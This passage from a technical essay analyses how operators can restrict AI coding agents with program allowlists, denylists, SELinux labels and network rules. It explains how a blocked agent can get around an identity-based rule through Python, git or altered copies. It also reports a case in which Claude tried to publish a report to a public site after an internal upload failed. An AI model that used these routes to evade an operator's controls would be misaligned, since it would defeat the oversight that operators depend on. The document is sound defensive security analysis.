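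Every check has identified Python correctly. It has the approved path, its hash is on the list, its label is `tool_exec_t`, and it came from the distribution's package. The agent hasn't renamed, copied or padded fetch, and fetch never runs. A more exact check would only confirm that this is the genuine Python. The operator wanted to forbid downloading, but the rule forbids only one program that can do it.

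Checking scripts as well doesn't solve this for a coding agent. If Python ran only scripts the operator had approved, the agent couldn't run anything it had just written. If the operator instead approved every script in the project directory, that would include the downloading script. An approved script may also be able to download if it accepts a web address as input.

The problem also arises with compiled programs such as git, which the operator approved by name and which normally copies projects from other computers. An agent that needs code from the internet may even find git a more obvious choice than an interpreter. A harness rule can block just the git commands that use the network, but the rule then relies on the text of the command instead of the identity of the program.

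Microsoft's recommended block list for App Control, which includes msbuild, deals with the problem by blocking legitimate programs that can run code of a user's choosing. This works well on an office computer where nobody compiles software, but a coding agent needs a shell, an interpreter and often a compiler, which are the programs with the broadest abilities. The list also covers programs that could undermine App Control, rather than every program that can download a file.

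### Limits on what the agent's processes can do

The operator can block the download itself by limiting the agent's network access. A network rule applies when a process tries to connect, whatever program the process is running and however its code was loaded. Red Hat draws this distinction between its own tools, saying that SELinux controls how applications behave but doesn't determine which ones are trusted, so it complements an allowlisting service such as fapolicyd.

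In the SELinux policy from the running example, Python shares the harness's domain and network access. The operator can fix this by adding a transition that moves the shell into a new domain without network access. Git, Python and everything else the shell starts then stay in that domain unless another rule moves them. Only the harness remains in `agent_t` and can reach the language model.

| What the agent does | The operator blocks fetch by identity | The operator blocks network access for the agent's commands |
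|---|---|---|
| Starts fetch | The system refuses | fetch starts but can't connect |
| Runs a Python script that downloads a file | The script downloads it | The script can't connect |
| Copies a project from the internet with git | Git downloads it | Git can't connect |
| Deletes the project's files with a Python script | The script deletes them | The script deletes them |

With the network rule in place, the operator hardly needs the rule against fetch. The network rule also limits a padded copy, a library from the build directory and code that a runtime generates in memory. The last row needs a different limit, such as a sandbox that restricts which files the agent's commands can change.

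The network rule also blocks useful connections, so the agent can't install a package or send its changes to a code-hosting site. An operator can allow selected addresses through a proxy, a server that passes on only permitted connections. Every program under the rule can then reach those addresses, including fetch if it is allowed to start. The rule still limits which computers the agent can contact, but it gives the operator much less control over what the agent downloads from them. If one of the allowed addresses is a large code-hosting site, the agent can download anything users have published there.

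The rule also has to cover every process that acts for the agent. Claude Code's local tool servers, for example, run outside its sandbox. If one of them can download files on request, a limit on shell commands doesn't prevent those downloads.

Identity still matters under this arrangement, because somebody has to decide which process gets the wider rights. Weston and Huruli describe Azure Linux with OS Guard, a system built to run containers that uses both kinds of control. IPE allows only programs from trusted, verified volumes to run, and SELinux restricts what the running processes can reach. In the running example, the harness gets its network access because its file has a particular label, so the operator has to make sure the agent can't replace that file or change the libraries and scripts the harness loads.

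## What changes when the agent adapts to the rule

Suppose a nightly job on the operator's computer uses fetch to download a price list. If the operator blocks fetch, the job fails every night until somebody rewrites it, because it is a fixed workload. A coding agent that needs the same list may instead adapt, which means working out and trying another way to finish its task. The harness passes the message "Permission denied" to the model, which can try something else in its next request.

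Agents can adapt without any wish to break a rule. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is too eager to help, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions planted in material it reads, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. The reason probably affects how long an agent keeps trying. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions may continue after the one or two refusals that might stop an overeager agent.

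Much of the established advice on program rules assumes something closer to the nightly job. Sedgewick and colleagues consider allowlisting more practical on centrally managed computers with "a consistent application workload", such as a public kiosk that runs only a web browser. MITRE's reasons for denylisting a program include known vulnerabilities in an old version and the lack of a valid licence. An outdated program won't try another way to start when it is blocked, but Sedgewick and colleagues warn that some users will bypass a control to run unauthorised software if doing so is easy. An agent can look for alternatives much faster than a person, and often nobody is watching.

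### The argument from adaptation

The case against identity rules for such agents has three premises:

1. A rule recognises a program by one attribute, such as its path, hash or label.
2. The agent can change that attribute, or get the same result from something with a different one.
3. The system permits whatever the rule doesn't mention.

If all three are true, an agent that is capable enough and makes enough attempts will find something that does the job and that the rule doesn't cover.

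Some rules combine several attributes, as App Control's FilePublisher rules and fapolicyd's integrity check do. Requiring both a path and a hash makes an allow rule stricter, because the agent needs a file that matches both, but it makes a deny rule easier to escape, because the agent only has to change one of them. An operator who wants to deny fetch by path and by hash should write two separate rules, so that either match is enough to block it.

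Whether the agent can change an attribute also depends on the direction. To escape a deny rule, it needs a version of fetch without the attribute that the rule names. To pass an allow rule, it needs a version with an approved attribute, which is usually much harder to get:

| Attribute | Can the agent make a version of fetch without the denied attribute? | Can the agent make a version of fetch with an approved attribute? |
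|---|---|---|
| Path | Yes, by copying it | Only if it can write to an approved location |
| SHA-256 hash | Yes, by padding a copy | There is no known practical way |
| SELinux type | Usually, because a copy normally gets a new type | Only if the policy lets it assign an approved type or write to files that have one |
| Publisher's signature | Yes, because altering a copy invalidates the signature | Only with an approved publisher's private key |

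An attribute is protected if the agent can't give it to a file of its choice. The right-hand column shows what the operator has to protect. Protecting paths and labels depends on permissions and policy, which the operator can get wrong. Protecting hashes and signatures depends mainly on cryptography and on who holds the keys.

Protecting the attributes that the rule checks is only a partial defence, because the agent may get the same result through an approved interpreter such as Python, without changing or running fetch.

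An allowlist contradicts the remaining premise because it blocks anything not on it. Cowan conceded something similar about paths in 2008 when he called a rule that forbids changes to one path "broken". *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a polemical essay for security practitioners, puts "Default Permit" first on its list and "Enumerating Badness" second. Its author regularly used about 15 programs and had another 20 or 30 installed, while a typical antivirus package recognized more than 75,000 viruses, so listing the good programs was less work.

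An allowlist has less of an advantage over a denylist for a coding agent, which creates new programs as it works and needs some very versatile ones. An allowlist that includes a shell and Python still leaves the agent many ways to do things. But the agent is limited to what the approved programs can do, and the operator can review the list in advance. Under a denylist, the agent can also use any other program that isn't listed, including ones it writes itself.

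### Repetition and search

A deterministic rule gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. If AppArmor refuses to start /usr/bin/fetch once, it will refuse every later attempt, unless somebody changes the profile or the agent starts the program from a different process. If a rule blocks fetch by its hash, a later attempt can succeed because an update has changed the hash, but repeating the request has no effect.

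People are less consistent than classifiers. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. A classifier can still judge two versions of the same request differently. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, an early version of the classifier missed 17%.

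Such errors matter more when the agent can try again. If a check missed 10% of attempts, each independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would pass about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and at least one of twenty about 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that blocks one version of a request will often block the next for the same reason. These figures therefore probably overstate the risk from rewording alone.

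Searching is different from repeating because each attempt gives the rule a new input. Suppose there are 100 ways to get a result and a denylist blocks 95 of them. The agent doesn't know which five remain and tries different ways in random order. The chance that all of its first *k* attempts fail is

(95/100) × (94/99) × … × ((95 − *k* + 1)/(100 − *k* + 1)).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that it has found an open way:

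| Different ways tried | The list blocks 95 of 100 | The list blocks 99 of 100 | The list blocks all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 42% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 68% | 20% | 0% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% | 0% |

Each added rule slows the agent's search for a way around the rules, but only blocking every way stops it. A capable model can use information about what many programs do to try the likeliest ways first, so it may need fewer attempts than the table suggests. But the operator is also most likely to have blocked the common ways.

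*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 denylists for coding agents. For each of seven kinds of file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that blocked the operation missed some commands that could perform it. For reading files, an average of 217 commands were missing. These lists matched command text, the weakest kind of name, so the percentages don't carry over to rules that use hashes or labels.

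A content rule handles renaming better than a name rule does. In a 2026 test with a coding agent, Di Donato of the company Ona found that a content rule stopped renamed and copied programs but didn't cover every way of running code. Di Donato reported only one demonstration, and Ona sells the tool that applied the rule.

Neither result shows how often agents get past a rule during ordinary work, whether by searching for a way around it or just by writing a command in an unexpected form. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto between mid-May and August 2026 included at least one refusal by the classifier. Agents there evidently had regular reason to look for another way to proceed, but the figure doesn't distinguish those that found an acceptable alternative from those that tried to get around the refusal.

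### Why an incomplete rule can still help

When an agent tries different programs to find one the rule allows, each failed attempt can produce a log entry, and a series of refusals for different programs within a few minutes looks unlike normal work. Guidance on application control from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, recommends logging both allowed and blocked programs, ideally with the file's name, the time and the user. A log of only blocked programs would miss the attempt that succeeds. The user's name helps only if the agent has its own account, because on a developer's laptop the agent and the developer may appear under the same name.

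A log doesn't stop anything unless a person or program acts on it in time. Claude Code automatically acts on its classifier's refusals. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if no user is present. This weakens the argument's assumption that the agent has enough attempts. In the invented example with 95 of 100 ways blocked, an agent limited to three attempts has a 14% chance of success, compared with 42% for ten. However, the limit counts only the classifier's refusals. If AppArmor or SELinux refuses to start a program, the harness receives an ordinary error message, so the operator would need a separate way to count those refusals.

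Most tasks can also be done in a permitted way, and an agent that adapts may find it. Anthropic says that after a refusal, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user, but it gives no figure. To encourage this, the harness returns the refusal with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith and not "route around the block". Under this design, which Anthropic calls "deny-and-continue", an agent that is refused by mistake usually loses one attempt instead of the whole session.

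The same ability therefore makes an agent both more useful and harder to restrict. If fetch fails, the agent might ask the developer for the price list, use a copy already in the project, or download it with Python. Only the download goes against the operator's purpose, but the model can't infer that from a bare "Permission denied". A refusal that explains the purpose ("this agent may not download files") also rules out downloading by other means. This works only with an agent that follows its instructions. The model can disregard the explanation as it can any other instruction, and the explanation could help an agent under an attacker's control plan its next attempt.

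Operators may also prefer an incomplete denylist because a strict allowlist takes up working time. Sedgewick and colleagues note that an allowlist can block newly patched software as unknown, which delays organisations that install patches quickly. They say organisations will need dedicated staff to manage it, as they would for antivirus software, and that allowlisting is generally not feasible on home and small-office computers without central management. Many developers run agents on computers that also lack central management.

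People may remove a control that inconveniences them. Sedgewick and colleagues list users finding and disabling the allowlisting software as a typical problem. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks altogether. Garner Health made the mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-maintained command allowlists. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, but their experience shows why an operator might accept a weaker rule that people leave switched on. Sedgewick and colleagues also note, though, that a system that needs more maintenance may cost less in the long run if it prevents more incidents.

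### The attributes NIST and Australia recommend

Neither Sedgewick and colleagues nor the Australian Signals Directorate wrote their advice on program rules for AI agents. Both were mainly concerned with malicious and unapproved software. They still had to consider opponents who change a file to get it past a rule, so their advice bears directly on the premise about changing attributes:

| Attribute | Sedgewick and colleagues | Australian Signals Directorate |
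|---|---|---|
| File name | Too general to use alone | Unsuitable |
| Path | Very weak alone, but stronger if only administrators can add or change files | Suitable if permissions prevent unauthorised changes |
| File size | Only with other attributes | Not listed |
| Publisher's signature | Reliable, but may allow old versions and unwanted products | Suitable if the rule includes publisher and product names |
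| Hash | Accurate wherever the file is, but needs constant updates | Suitable |

The Australian Signals Directorate also rejects package names and "any other easily changed application attribute". Under that test, a path is acceptable only when the people the rule restricts can't change what is there. The agency's June guidelines for system hardening (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) set two requirements for path rules. Only approved users may modify approved files and write to approved folders, and only approved users may change the permissions on those files and folders. The second requirement is needed because anyone who can change the permissions can restore their own write access.

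The two sources differ on combining methods. Sedgewick and colleagues say signatures together with hashes generally give the most accurate and comprehensive control but can take considerable work to maintain. When a publisher releases a patch, the administrator should check its signature and then add its hash to the list. The administrator also has to remove the hashes of old versions with known vulnerabilities, or those versions can still run. The Australian guidelines accept one reliable method or a combination, and the Australian Signals Directorate's template for government systems, *Application control*, uses hash, publisher and path rules together.

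Requiring both a signature and a hash makes sense for programs that rarely change. The operator could require both for the harness, which has wider network access than anything else the agent uses, but doing so for every test program would stop the agent's work.

The advice also differs on where the list should come from. Sedgewick and colleagues accept starting with a scan of a clean computer, meaning a new installation that no user has touched. The Australian guidelines say it is more secure to decide which programs the organisation needs than to approve whatever is already installed. The difference matters when an agent adapts, because a scan would list fetch, which came with the system, along with other installed programs that can download files. A list based on the agent's tasks would leave out most of these programs.

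The Australian agency doesn't count a cloud-based reputation check as application control, so App Control's reputation option wouldn't meet its definition on its own. The agency does recommend using Microsoft's list of blocked applications alongside the allowlist, to stop attackers from misusing legitimate Microsoft programs that most organisations approve by default. Used this way, the denylist only removes a few versatile programs from a set the operator has already restricted, so a program missing from both lists still doesn't run.

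A stricter Australian requirement prevents ordinary users from running script engines, including PowerShell and the Windows Command Prompt, because an approved program could otherwise do what a blocked one does. An office worker may never notice the restriction, but a coding agent on Windows normally uses one of these programs for every command.

The folders where an agent works cause a similar conflict. Microsoft's *Essential Eight application control*, which explains how to meet the Australian requirements on Windows, advises against path rules for users' profiles and temporary folders because users can write there. It recommends publisher or hash rules instead, but neither suits a program that an agent has just compiled. Sedgewick and colleagues mention trusted updaters, whose files go onto the allowlist automatically. Compiler rules extend this to new builds. Neither they nor the Australian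 agency lists security labels among the attributes for identifying programs, although SELinux can use a label to let an untrusted new program run with fewer rights.
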